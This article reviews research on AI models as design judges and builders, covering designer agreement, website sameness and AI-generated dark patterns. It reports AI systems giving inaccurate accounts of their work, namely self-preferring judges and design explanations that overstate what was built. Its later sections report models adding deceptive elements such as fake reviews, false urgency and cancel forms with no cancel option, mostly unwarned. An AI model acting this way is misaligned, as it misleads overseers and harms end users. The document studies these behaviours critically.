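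On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.248. They also recorded whether the winner was slightly or much better, and agreement fell to 38.6% when both the choice and the margin had to match. Some of that drop arose because designers used the scale differently. One called the winner "much better" in 94% of pairs, while another did so in about one pair in 600.

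Designers' agreement varied with the kind of screen. They agreed on 72% of comparisons between forms, but only 54 to 57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of legal terms. The gym's cancellation page is similar to a form, so designers might agree about it more often than about the gym's home page.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. They also differed over light or dark colours, large photographs or plain text, and one prominent button or many visible controls. These are all sensible preferences.

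Some of the disagreement may not be a matter of taste. The 600 comparisons took about 90 minutes, or about nine seconds each, and both screens in a pair came from capable models. Some designers changed their minds while choosing, and Peng and colleagues did not measure how often a designer would give the same answer twice.

Personalised judges, each trained on 360 of one designer's own choices, predicted that designer's choice on new pairs 60.2% of the time. A single judge trained on every designer's choices, with 20 times as much data, was right 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 57.7% of the time without any examples. The personalised judges' 2.7-point gain over the shared judge is small for 360 examples, and another designer picked at random would probably have done slightly better than the personalised judge.

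Disagreement among these 20 designers also limits how well any single judge can match them all. Even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual designer at most about 77% of the time.

"Matches human taste" could therefore mean agreeing with most designers, with the head of design, or with the people who will use the product, and a judge tuned to one of these may suit the others less well. A company has to decide whose taste it wants before it can measure whether a model matches it. Rajasekaran chose his own, which is reasonable for a product he is responsible for.

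### Choosing a page and correcting one

Designers' feedback seems to be more consistent when they can say what is wrong with a page or fix it themselves. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 designers at a large technology company gave feedback on AI-generated web pages in four ways, spending about ten minutes on each. When they wrote comments or drew notes on a screenshot, a model revised the page accordingly. Six members of the research team then compared each pair of versions without knowing which the designer had favoured or improved.

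| How designers gave feedback | Pieces of feedback | How often researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Writing comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Drawing notes on the page | 181 | 63.6% |
| Editing the page directly | 64 | 76.1% |

For choices between unedited pages, the researchers agreed with the designers no more often than chance. Few of these choices were easy, because the team had already filtered out the weakest pages. The edited pages were easier to judge because the researchers saw a flawed page next to a version that a professional had spent three or four minutes repairing. The difference in agreement therefore can't show that designers agree more on taste when they edit.

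It does suggest a better way to teach an automated judge, which is to show it how designers repair flawed designs. If the total on a checkout page is hard to find, one designer might colour it and another might move it somewhere more prominent. They might never agree on which repair is better, but both repairs show the judge what was wrong with the original.

Wu and colleagues used each kind of feedback to train an automated judge, then used the judge to train a model that generates pages. The sketched notes worked best and direct edits also helped, but the 1,063 simple choices made the generator slightly worse. After training with a judge built from only 181 sketched notes, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder produced pages that the reviewers preferred to GPT-5's. The reviewers were the same six researchers, so the results reflect expert opinion within one team, and no users took part. GPT-5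 is also several generations old. Still, a company that wants a judge for its own products would probably do better to save its designers' corrections, much as OpenAI's team collected code review comments, than to have designers pick the better of two designs.

### When people have written the criteria

Agreement is much higher when reviewers check whether a specific statement is true. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and fix the flaws in 58 proposals for changes to large open-source projects, such as Linux and Python. Its rubric contains 1,726 criteria that record what the projects' own experts said about the proposals. For one proposal, about programs that need several processors at once, a good review had to point out that two such programs could each take half of the processors and wait forever for the other half.

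To test whether models could mark the agents' reviews against these criteria, two people marked 28 of the reviews, making 852 checks in all. The two people agreed on 89.6% of the checks, and a single model verdict agreed with a person's on 89.9%. The kappas, which correct for the roughly 58% agreement expected by chance, were 0.75 and 0.74, so easy items don't explain the result. A majority vote over nine verdicts from three models matched 95.8% of the checks on which both people agreed.

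For this kind of check, a model can substitute for a human reviewer about as well as another human can. The sample was small, with two people and 14 proposals, and the criteria concern software specifications rather than screens. The method should carry over to design where somebody can write a similarly specific criterion, such as "The page states the date on which the membership ends." A vaguer criterion, such as "The page feels trustworthy," would probably lead to much of the disagreement that Peng and colleagues found.

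Models drafted the criteria from the experts' discussions, but researchers had to rewrite, split, merge or drop 24% of the drafts. The agents did much worse when they had to find the flaws without seeing the rubric. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent. The agents were weakest on scope, rationale and high-level design decisions, where they met an average of 11.1% of the criteria.

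Agents also noticed ambiguities and contradictions more reliably than omissions. One such omission was in Anthropic's game maker, which gave no hint to create characters before building a level. The scoring is a little harsh because agents got no credit for valid points the experts had not raised. Even so, models seem much better at checking items on a list than at working out what the list should include.

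### Judges that use the page

An open-ended critique can be useful without matching a designer's, as long as it leads to a better page. *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critiques from eight models improved 41 working interfaces, including pricing pages, booking forms and dashboards. Eleven were based on real products and 30 were invented. The software required each model to try out enough of the page before stopping, which should prevent the superficial testing that Rajasekaran had to correct. The model then wrote a critique, Claude Code used it to repair the page, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored the result from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of usability.

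Pages improved slightly on average whichever model wrote the critiques, with gains of 0.14 to 0.22 over the original pages' average of 3.27. The critiques helped most with how the page responds to a click or an entry, where scores rose by 0.24 to 0.44. They did little to shorten tasks that took too many steps, perhaps because Claude Code had instructions to preserve the way the page worked. Part of the gain may come from Claude Code rather than the critiques, because the main comparison was with the original pages, not with pages Claude Code had repaired without a critique.

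Six people with experience in user-experience design or front-end programming also rated the repaired pages, without knowing which model had written which critique. Their ranking of the eight models had a correlation of 0.635 with the automated ranking, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. That figure is rather uncertain because there were only eight models. GPT-5.4 came first in both rankings, but Kimi K2.5 fell from second in the automated ranking to sixth in the human one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from last to fifth.

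People gave noticeably higher ratings than the automated judge to dashboards, data visualisations, chatbots and mobile screens. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge was less sensitive to qualities like visual coherence and polish. The judge's scores seem good enough to tell whether a set of critiques helped at all, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar results. The study compared the judge with expert opinion and did not measure whether ordinary users finished their tasks more often.

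Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface*, measured whether agents, rather than people, could finish tasks. They had models build 52 small applications and collected 30 tasks for each, 1,560 in total. GPT-5 wrote the tasks and people removed the poor ones. An agent then attempted the tasks by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and the model that had built the application revised it in response to what went wrong.

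When GPT-5 was the builder, this feedback raised the share of tasks that the applications supported from 67.9% to 81.5%, but the share that the agent completed rose only from 24.5% to 26.0%. The agent's success rate on supported tasks fell from about 36% to 32%, perhaps because the newly supported tasks were harder. The feedback was therefore useful for finding missing functions but did much less to make GPT-5's applications easier to operate. With Qwen3-Coder, a weaker builder, the share of completed tasks rose more, from 7.3% to 19.0%.

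The revisions also gave the applications less decoration, stronger contrast and simpler layouts, and added "increase" and "reduce" buttons beside the sliders in one of them. Some of these changes would probably help people too, especially those with poor eyesight or unsteady hands, but Lin and colleagues were designing for agents and did not check whether people liked the results.

If an agent can't cancel a membership on a gym's web page, someone should find out why. Agents in 2025 failed so often that the agent, rather than the page, probably caused many of the failures, but this should matter less as agents improve. Even when an agent succeeds, people may still find cancelling difficult, because an agent can click past three half-price offers without getting annoyed or giving up.

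### Standing in for users

Companies often compare two versions of a page with an A/B test, which shows each version to a random share of real visitors and counts how many do what the company wants. These tests take time and need many visitors. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict how people would respond to a screenshot. In training, a larger model explained why each recorded answer fitted better than the alternatives, and the small model learned to give an explanation along with its answer.

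The model was tested against three kinds of human response: A/B test winners, which reflect behaviour, designers' choices between app screens, and users' ratings of websites. Only the website ratings came with profiles of the people who gave them, so the model could simulate particular users there, as it also did in a separate test about in-car screens.

| What the model had to predict | Simple baseline | Model without this training | PerceptUI |
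|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test winner among 300 pairs, average over both orders | 50% | 61.9% (GPT-5) | 74.3% |
| The same winner, correct in both orders | 25% | 31.1% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Designers' choice between two app screens | 50% | 55.4% (GPT-5) | 79.3% |
| One user's exact rating of a website, from 1 to 9 | 24.1% | 29.5% (GPT-5.5) | 43.5% |

The order of the two screenshots had a large effect. GPT-5 identified the A/B winner 89.8% of the time when the winner was shown second but only 33.9% of the time when it was shown first, because the model tended to choose the second screenshot regardless of content. PerceptUI reduced this bias but still scored 86.4% and 62.1%. Those scores imply that it was right in both orders for at least 48.5% of pairs, so the published figure of 44.3% for this measure can't be quite correct. Either way, it got roughly half of the pairs wrong in at least one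 order. Anyone who uses a model to compare designs should run each comparison in both orders and ignore verdicts that change.

Counting only exact matches as correct makes PerceptUI's rating predictions look worse than they are. They were off by an average of 0.88 points on the nine-point scale. PerceptUI also estimated fairly well how ratings would spread across a group, which design teams often need to know. Its critiques of app screens were weaker, scoring 0.54 for quality compared with 0.75 for critiques by human designers.

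Bougie and colleagues describe PerceptUI as a tool for early evaluation and want real users to confirm final decisions. One reason is that it evaluates only screenshots, so it would pass a cancellation button that looks clear but does nothing.

Predicting behaviour can also be the wrong goal, because the version of the gym's page with the pre-ticked pause might well win an A/B test. Bougie and colleagues warn that teams could use such predictions to make interfaces more manipulative.

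### Which reviews a model can take over

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work in Epoch AI's November 2026 test of six models on its staff's regular tasks. Few of these tasks resemble interface design, but the result fits Rajasekaran's experience of agents that praised their own mediocre pages. This bias matters most when a company is deciding whether an agent's design is good enough to replace a designer's, because the agent's own model would be a poor judge. Epoch's results also suggest that a general ranking is a weak guide to which model to use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

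The evidence is strongest for letting models check work against specific criteria that people have written or approved. The gym could have a model confirm that the cancellation page names the last day of membership and shows no offer before the confirmation. A person would still need to check a sample of the verdicts, because *SLR-Eval* tested software proposals, and screens may be harder to read.

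Models can also try out a page and list possible faults. Their critiques lead to modest improvements. If a person decides which faults matter, a false alarm wastes only a little time. Simulated users seem good enough to narrow a dozen drafts to three for real people to test.

The studies give much less support for relying on a model to notice what a product lacks, set its scope, or replace user testing. The agents in *SLR-Eval* were worst at scope and design decisions, and a screenshot can't show where users get stuck.

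Models are bad at predicting which of two competent designs a designer will choose, but so are other designers. If professionals would split evenly over two login screens, a model that picks either one probably does little harm. The manager may still want to choose because it is her gym and she has to live with the result, but she has no good reason to think most designers would agree with her.

None of these studies tested whether a judge gives proper weight to users' interests when they conflict with the company's. Wang and colleagues come closest, since one of their seven criteria covers whether users can understand costs and consequences before they commit. But a page could meet that criterion and still have a pause option ticked by default, as long as it explained the option clearly.

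## Why products built with one AI tool look alike

Someone who judges a page on its own can't tell how many other pages look like it, so Boussioux and colleagues compared 73 websites that master's students at the University of Washington had built with AI. By the study's main measure, the 73 sites amounted to about twelve distinct designs, although each was for a different real organisation. These included taco trucks, wedding photographers, a weightlifting gym and a school in India. The course strongly recommended Lovable. Each student had to show the site to somebody from the business and to a possible customer, and then revise it. Two of the 15 marks covered both how well the site represented the business and "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics".

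### From 73 websites to twelve designs

Boussioux and colleagues ran a full-page screenshot of each homepage through DINOv3, an image model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar content and structure get similar lists. They measured the similarity of two pages as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical pages and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

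The average similarity across all 2,628 pairs of sites was 0.228. The median similarity between each site and its closest match among the other 72 was 0.49. The most similar pair, at 0.86, were sites that different students made for two IT consultancies. Both had a dark opening banner, gradient accents and sections arranged in much the same way.

The Vendi score converts these similarities into an effective number of designs. In the version the study uses, this works out as:

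effective number = 1 / average of (similarity²) over all pairs, including each site paired with itself

Suppose ten pages fall into two groups of five identical pages, and the groups have nothing in common. Half of the comparisons give 1 and half give 0, so the average is 0.5 and the effective number is 2. For the 73 websites, the effective number was 12.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 15.

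The formula would give about 15 even if there were no look-alikes and every pair of sites had exactly the average similarity of 0.228, so this result doesn't mean that the students produced twelve templates and copied each one six times. Boussioux and colleagues also sorted the sites into groups. Six groups contained 64 of the 73 sites, but the number of groups ranged from three to twelve depending on the settings.

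The concrete details are more convincing. The largest group, of 21 sites, had a banner above a grid of equal cards, and it included two IT firms, a barber and a credit-card rewards app. Over half of the sites used Playfair Display or Cormorant Garamond for headings. Half used Inter for the main text, which Anthropic had listed among its models' safe choices. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about which group its site belonged to.

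The students could avoid the pattern, since the most original site had an average similarity of only 0.04 to the rest. The first screens also varied more from site to site than the whole pages did, so much of the shared structure was further down the page.

### What the students decided

Nine students recorded themselves thinking aloud as they worked, for eight hours in total. Most of them typed a request, waited, looked at the result and asked for a change. In the eight rounds with usable speech and text, they voiced 38 wishes but typed only 27 of them. One student said aloud that the site should not use any AI-generated images but left this out of the prompt.

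Users' first prompts gave the tool content and asked it for whole pages. In later prompts, users mostly adjusted what was already there, often with words such as "professional" or "inviting" that suit almost any business.

The students made 440 spoken judgements about the results, and only 15 concerned originality. Most were about whether something worked or looked nice. In 14 of the 54 rounds, the student said nothing evaluative at all. Yet 48 of the 78 written reflections from the course discuss originality or the generic look of AI output, so many students cared about it. They rarely checked for it while they were working. (Gemini 2.5 Pro did the first coding of the recordings, and people had not finished checking it, so these counts are provisional.)

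When the students talked about who had made something, they credited the AI about twice as often as themselves. They still felt in charge, with an average rating of 67 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant that the student had led. Satisfaction with the AI averaged 6.4 out of 7, and the perceived quality of the site averaged 6.1. None of these ratings had a detectable correlation with how original the site was (0.06, 0.00 and 0.13), though a weak correlation could have gone undetected with only 57 or 58 answers.

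Boussioux and colleagues call this "authored ignorance". A student sees one polished page that matches the request but cannot see everyone else's, whereas the platform could compare them all. The explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure how original students thought their sites were. Their sense of authorship was also partly justified, since they supplied content, had faults corrected and acted on feedback, even if the resulting design was a common one.

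The businesses didn't notice either. In 65 accounts of feedback sessions, nobody asked for a site to look less like other sites. One coffee house owner wanted the opening hours and location at the top because staff spent too much time answering calls about them.

### The missing control group

The study shows that these sites resembled one another, but not how much of the resemblance AI caused, because no group of students built the same sites without AI. Students working by hand or with an ordinary template might also have made similar sites. All 73 students made promotional pages after the same lecture and with the same instructions, and some pasted text from the assignment into their prompts. They may have seen one another's work, and some may have used a tool other than Lovable. People also have yet to confirm that DINOv3's similarity scores match how similar the sites look to them. Boussioux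 and colleagues plan to compare the students' sites with agency-designed sites from before generative AI and with sites made from templates.

Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison in *Design Creativity Bench*. They gave 15 recent models and a group of human designers the same 160 briefs for screens such as dashboards and settings pages. The briefs came in pairs that shared a goal but were for different kinds of product. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much two designs differed.

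| Designs compared | AI models | With human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief | 0.592 (two models from different companies) | 0.764 (a model and a human) |
| Same goal, different kind of product | 0.581 (one model's two designs) | 0.902 (two human designs) |

The models' designs were more repetitive than the human designs, but every model met over 90% of its briefs' requirements. The human designs met 98.0%, so designs could be more varied without being less useful.

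The second row somewhat exaggerates the gap. Several designers made the human designs, and two people will usually differ more than one model differs from itself. The designers also adapted examples from public galleries, and nobody asked the models for variety. Rusia and colleagues work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools. Still, the models produced these pages without a platform such as Lovable, which suggests that much of the sameness comes from the models themselves.

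Switching models may not keep a product distinctive for long. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other companies' models, but they changed least from one kind of product to another. A gym that used it might stand out at first, but probably wouldn't once other gyms in town used it too.

### Many people, one set of defaults

A model tends to fill the gaps in a prompt the same way each time, as *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) also observes. The proposed explanation is that products look alike because many people leave the same things open and so get the same answers.

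Suppose a gym and a dentist each need a home page, with ten choices to make and five sensible options for each. If two people chose independently and had no favourites, their pages would match on two of the ten choices on average. Now suppose a model makes all ten choices for both pages, picking its favourite option 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The pages would then match on six or seven on average. If the model made only seven of the choices, and the gym manager and the dentist each made the other three themselves, the pages would still match on about five.

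In experiments on short stories that Boussioux and colleagues discuss, writers read a model's ideas and then wrote their own stories, which stayed close to those ideas, an effect called anchoring. A gym manager who asks an AI tool for a website, by contrast, has no draft of her own for the model to influence, so the model's default design becomes her page unless she objects.

A writer can reduce anchoring by drafting something before looking at the model's ideas. Somebody who can't design a page can't make that first draft, so they have to state preferences or choose between alternatives, and they may still anchor on the first page they see. Shin and colleagues warn that the first plausible design makes other directions harder to explore, which fits Wen's experience with coding tools.

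The gym example also suggests two remedies. People can specify more of the choices, or developers can make the model's choices less predictable. Triaridis and colleagues tried the second. They had a model compare a collection of existing web pages and list the features that varied. For each new page, a program randomly drew a combination of features, with odds that roughly matched how often the combination occurred in the collection, and a model built a page with those features. For ten GPT-5.5 pages made from one prompt, the variety of the screenshots, measured by Vendi score, rose from 2.4 to 3.5 with a collection of realistic pages and to 4.1 with a simpler, synthetic collection. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the realistic collection made almost no difference.

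This requires nothing from the user, which is a large advantage. The method can make pages differ from one another, but a randomly drawn layout may suit the gym no better than the default did.

### When the explanation is better than the page

AI design tools often explain their choices, which can make a default sound like a decision made for a particular customer. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) tested in *Design Theater* whether such explanations match the interfaces they accompany. They gave each of five tools 24 tasks, which produced 120 interfaces with explanations. They then extracted every claim specific enough to check, such as a promise that tabs would work from the keyboard. Two people rated each claim 1 if the tool had carried it out fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all, and the score is the average.

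A second measure covered requirements that were implicit in the prompt. Each task had two usability principles built into it. For example, someone filling in a booking form needs a way to recover from a mistake, even if nobody asks for one.

| Tool | Stated reasons carried out | Unstated principles met | Unstated principles met in interactive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
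| Bolt | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The average score for stated reasons was 0.75, which Imteyaz and colleagues describe as roughly a quarter of the reasons going unimplemented. But partly implemented reasons earn half a mark, so the average doesn't show how many were left out entirely. A tool that fully implements six reasons out of ten, partly implements three and leaves out one also scores 0.75.

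The tools did worse on interaction. Four of the five met at most one of the 16 interaction principles, which included showing users what the system is doing, letting them stay in control and helping them recover from errors. The tools could not use outside code libraries, which may have made these principles harder to meet.

Claude followed its own stated reasons most faithfully, but it met only about half of the unstated principles. A reviewer who used Claude's own explanation as a checklist would therefore find that the page did most of what the explanation described, but could still miss principles that Claude had neither stated nor met.

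Professional language also suggests that somebody has thought about the design. A product manager can see whether the promised colours are there, but may not notice that a form has no way back after an error. Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which the way an AI presented its reasons affected people's trust, even though its decision stayed the same. They did not test how reviewers respond to these explanations, but a reviewer with forty screens to approve would be tempted to read the explanation instead of clicking through the screens.

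An AI tool's explanations can also make it harder to notice that its designs look alike. In an example from Shin and colleagues, an AI asked for a Japanese retailer's website produced a sparse, minimalist page and justified the style as a Japanese cultural preference. However, research on Japanese web design suggests that many users in Japan prefer pages dense with information.

Imteyaz and colleagues also compared the tools' designs for the same task and concluded that they converged in appearance and layout, but the evidence for this is weak. The average visual distance between two tools ranged only from 0.119 to 0.151, but the range would be just as narrow if all five tools differed greatly from each other by similar amounts. The study also had no human designs for comparison. *Design Creativity Bench* is better evidence on this point.

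### Slowing people down on purpose

Shin and colleagues propose "productive friction", interrupting users when they would otherwise accept a default without noticing. If someone asks for a website for a São Paulo café, the tool would first show several contrasting styles, such as bright patterns or the city's architectural history, and ask which is closest. For a company, it would compare a draft with existing products and point out where it had drifted towards generic web conventions. Across the whole web, tools would offer a library of distinct styles next to the "Generate" button.

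Boussioux and colleagues suggest asking builders for a reference image, or for what the site should not look like, but they did not test these suggestions. They note that their students spent 61% of the generation time waiting, so some of this work need not make the process longer.

The closest experiment studied ideas instead of websites. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people in the UK to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In one group, people wrote an idea of up to ten words and GPT-4.1 developed it, which is close to how people build websites with AI. In another, the model offered analogies and asked questions while the person developed the idea.

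The questions led to more varied ideas than the rewriting did (by 0.76 standard deviations) and a stronger sense of ownership, but they also took more mental effort. Experts rated the ideas from both groups above those of people working without AI, by 0.55 standard deviations for rewriting and 0.36 for questions.

However, people who used an ordinary chatbot had ideas just as varied as those of people who answered questions. Maier and colleagues therefore give better evidence against letting the model take over than for adding friction. But the ordinary chatbot did not improve the quality of the ideas, so the questions seem to have offered a better combination of variety and quality.

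Two other studies suggest something similar. In *Brief2Design* (2026), making structured choices before generating an image took extra time but led to more diverse graphic designs. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that product ideas varied most when people worked without AI, and second most when a person identified the problem and the AI proposed the solution.

People may not accept the interruptions. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, had six designers use an AI tool that hid every second word of its answer, delivered it slowly or put it as a cryptic metaphor. One designer found the metaphors liberating. Another, who normally copied the AI's text word for word, called it "just annoying". This is only weak evidence, because the study was small and used the same order of conditions each time, but it suggests that the people who rely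 most on defaults may be the first to switch friction off. The tool also has to explain what the friction is for. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) warns that users can otherwise mistake deliberately rough output for an error.

Asking the user a few well-chosen questions seems more promising than slowing the whole process down. The gym manager could reasonably spend two minutes choosing between three different home pages, but she would gain nothing from waiting longer for a single one.

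### When sameness is useful

Familiar designs have advantages. A member who wants to cancel should find the link where other websites put it, and an original cancellation page would probably be worse. Boussioux and colleagues cite research by Landwehr and others showing that people prefer typical product designs at first sight, while unusual designs become more appealing with repeated exposure. Many visitors see a small business's website only once or twice, so an unusual design may not have time to grow on them.

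Websites were becoming more alike long before these AI tools existed. Goree and colleagues found in 2021 that differences in layout had fallen by over 30% after 2007, and attributed much of the convergence to shared code libraries. Shin and colleagues say Bootstrap and Tailwind CSS, two popular sets of ready-made styles and components, also made sites look generic. They think AI makes this worse because human designers often adjusted the templates a little, and because a team that adopts Bootstrap at least knows it has done so.

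The effect of similarity therefore depends on which parts of a product are alike. Shared conventions for menus, forms and error messages save people from learning each site anew. A shared typeface or banner helps visitors much less, and it can make a barber's site look like an IT firm's. The São Paulo and Japanese examples also show that a convention helps only the people who are used to it.

### Who pays for the sameness

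Each of the 73 students could deliver a decent website, and at least one restaurant owner adopted the result as the official site. The businesses were better off than if they had gone without a website or paid an agency. The drawback appears only when many businesses make the same choice, because each new look-alike makes the existing sites slightly harder to tell apart. Whoever adds one has little reason to take this effect into account.

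Having a website that looks like many others may do little harm to a local business. A gym competes with other gyms nearby, so it hardly matters if a thousand sites in other cities have the same card grid. If the local gyms' sites start to look alike, standing out becomes more valuable, and one gym may hire a designer. The businesses that can't afford one would be left with the common look, though they also gained the most from the tools. None of these studies measured whether businesses lose customers because their websites look similar.

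Visitors to these pages have less influence over how they look, and those whose local design traditions are rare in the training data may see those traditions less and less. Shin and colleagues add that future models will learn from today's generated pages, which could narrow the defaults further. A platform could track the variety of its output, but it may have little financial reason to, because it earns money from users who are satisfied with their pages, and the students were very satisfied.

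Shared defaults spread mistakes as well as styles. If a platform's standard page makes the cancel link too pale, thousands of businesses may publish that link without having chosen its color, and their customers will have to look for it. But the platform could fix the link on every new site by changing one default, which is much easier than persuading thousands of designers to fix their own.

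## Deceptive design that nobody asked for

A cancel link that is too pale may be an accident, but other defaults favour the business because models learn from web pages that often do the same. Harry Brignull, who coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that trick users into acting against their own interests, predicted this in *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* (2023), a book chapter on his website, Deceptive Design. He imagined a junior designer who asks an AI tool for a cookie notice that encourages people to accept, and gets back a deceptive one. He also expected AI to shrink design teams, leaving fewer people to object.

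### Twenty pages for a shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT to build web pages for a fictional shoe shop. Ten built a product catalogue, and ten built a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page so that more customers would buy the shop's own shoe or join the newsletter. They had to let ChatGPT decide how to do this, so they could not mention buttons or colours, or use words such as "force".

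Only six of the 20 first pages contained anything deceptive. After the two further requests, all 20 did, with an average of five deceptive elements per page and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts, limited-time offers, customer testimonials, and styling that drew attention to whatever the shop wanted people to choose.

Some of these are debatable. The count includes putting the shop's own shoe first on the page, which is normal for a shop, and a discount is honest if the shop honours it. The shop was fictional, so any review had to be made up. In one conversation, ChatGPT suggested replacing the invented text with real customer feedback "if available".

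ChatGPT could explain why its tricks worked, for instance that a countdown would create a fear of missing out, but it rarely warned about them. Krauß and colleagues found only one warning, that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions", which is a risk to the shop rather than to its customers. In a small follow-up with five sets of the same prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised legal and ethical concerns once, after building in several aggressive tactics.

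Most participants (seventeen) were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked directly about the design's morality, nine rated it positively and five were neutral. Only four objected to things like fake reviews, false urgency or a newsletter offer that was hard to decline. One participant called the page legitimate while mentioning that its reviews were made up. All the participants knew that no real customer would see these pages, and some might have been stricter about a real shop.

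### An audit of 1,080 components

Twenty conversations are too few to compare models or shop components. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) on 15 common components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. Each model built every component six times under each of three framings, for a total of 1,080 components: no stated priority, a list of business goals, and a list of principles meant to serve users.

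Four people with a background in interaction design looked for deceptive elements, and an element counted only if at least two of them agreed on it. They disagreed a lot at first. After they tightened their definitions, their agreement averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

They found at least one deceptive element in 603 components (55.8%) and two or more in 330 (30.6%). Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,061 elements into five categories from an existing classification. On the gym's cancellation page, the categories might look like this:

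- Interface interference (671 elements) uses the look of a page to push people towards a choice, or hides information from them. "Keep my membership" is a bright button and "cancel" is a grey link.
- Forced action (167) makes people do something extra before they can continue. The member has to create an online account before she can cancel.
- Social engineering (149) plays on social pressure or common biases. The button for leaving says "Give up my benefits".
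- Sneaking (37) hides or delays important information. Only after the last click does the member learn that her payments will resume in three months.
- Obstruction (37) makes a task needlessly difficult. The cancel link is three levels down under "Settings".

Cancellation forms were among the worst components, with deceptive elements in 59 of 72 (81.9%). Account creation forms had the same rate, membership sign-up forms reached 95.8%, and every banner advertising deals contained deceptive elements. Search panels (5.6%) and order tracking (6.9%) rarely contained any, presumably because a shop has little to gain from misleading people there.

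Many of the cancellation forms listed what the member would lose by leaving. The most extreme had a "Pause Membership" button and no way to cancel. If the gym manager's agent produced that form and she published it, she would probably break New York's rule, even though she hadn't asked for anything improper.

### How much of this is really deception

The 55.8% figure depends on a broad definition of deceptive design. The annotators also read each model's explanation of its design, and they could count a brightly coloured button as deceptive if the model wrote that the colour would "create urgency" or a positive association. This use of colour accounts for 226 of the 1,061 elements. Another 114 involved missing information, often a sign-up form with no privacy notice, though a real shop might display the notice elsewhere on the page. Even a warning that a member will lose a promotional price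 can be useful if it's true.

The framing with no stated priority was not quite neutral either, because Chen and colleagues told the models in all three framings to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website". Real shops use deceptive designs, so a faithful imitation would include some of them. The audit could also have missed some deception. The components had no JavaScript, the code that makes pages respond, so they could not include a working countdown or a pop-up that returns after the user closes it.

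Counting also gives a bright button and a missing cancel button the same weight. Lin (2026), in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, proposes weighting each element by the harm it could do: 1 point for pressure such as a guilt-inducing button, 3 for loss of time or privacy, and 5 for direct financial or legal harm. Suppose one version of the gym's page has a nagging pop-up and a "Give up my benefits" button, while another has only the pre-ticked pause, after which the charges start again. The first page is worse by a simple count, with two elements to one, but the second is worse by Lin's weights, with 5 points to 2, which is surely closer to how a member would see it.

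### Business goals and usability

The effect of the framing is easier to interpret than the overall rate, because the annotators applied the same definitions to all three groups.

| What the models should prioritise | Components with a deceptive element | Total deceptive elements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stated | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business goals | 68.3% | 504 |
| Principles for users | 46.7% | 263 |

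The business goals were ordinary, such as maximising sales, keeping people on the site longer and reducing abandoned carts. They didn't mention deception, but they raised the share of deceptive components by 15.8 percentage points. Most of the additional elements were interface interference. In the shoe shop experiment, too, most of the deception appeared after people asked for more sales or sign-ups.

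This is awkward for anyone who delegates design, because a business has good reasons to tell an agent its goals. "Help us keep more members" is a normal thing for a gym manager to write. She may be thinking of better classes or a friendlier welcome, but an agent building a cancellation page can only change that page.

The list of principles for users lowered the share by just 5.8 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reason may be that the list was about usability. It asked for highly visible functions, clear feedback, efficient tasks and consistency. A bright "Keep my membership" button is highly visible, gives clear feedback and lets people stay with a single click. It meets the principles and still works against the member who wants to leave. (Anthropic's rubric for judging web pages has the same gap.)

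### Asking for values instead of forbidding tricks

Chen and colleagues then tried three other instructions on six of the components, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The first told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. The second listed six kinds of deception to avoid, such as hiding important information. The third gave twelve rules based on human values, such as protecting users' economic interests, ensuring informed consent and helping people feel calm and in control. This produced 216 new components, 72 for each instruction. The table compares them with the matching components from the first study.

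| Instruction | Deceptive components out of 72 | From Gemini (of 36) | From DeepSeek (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 |
| Principles for users | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deception | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 |
| List of deceptive practices | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 |

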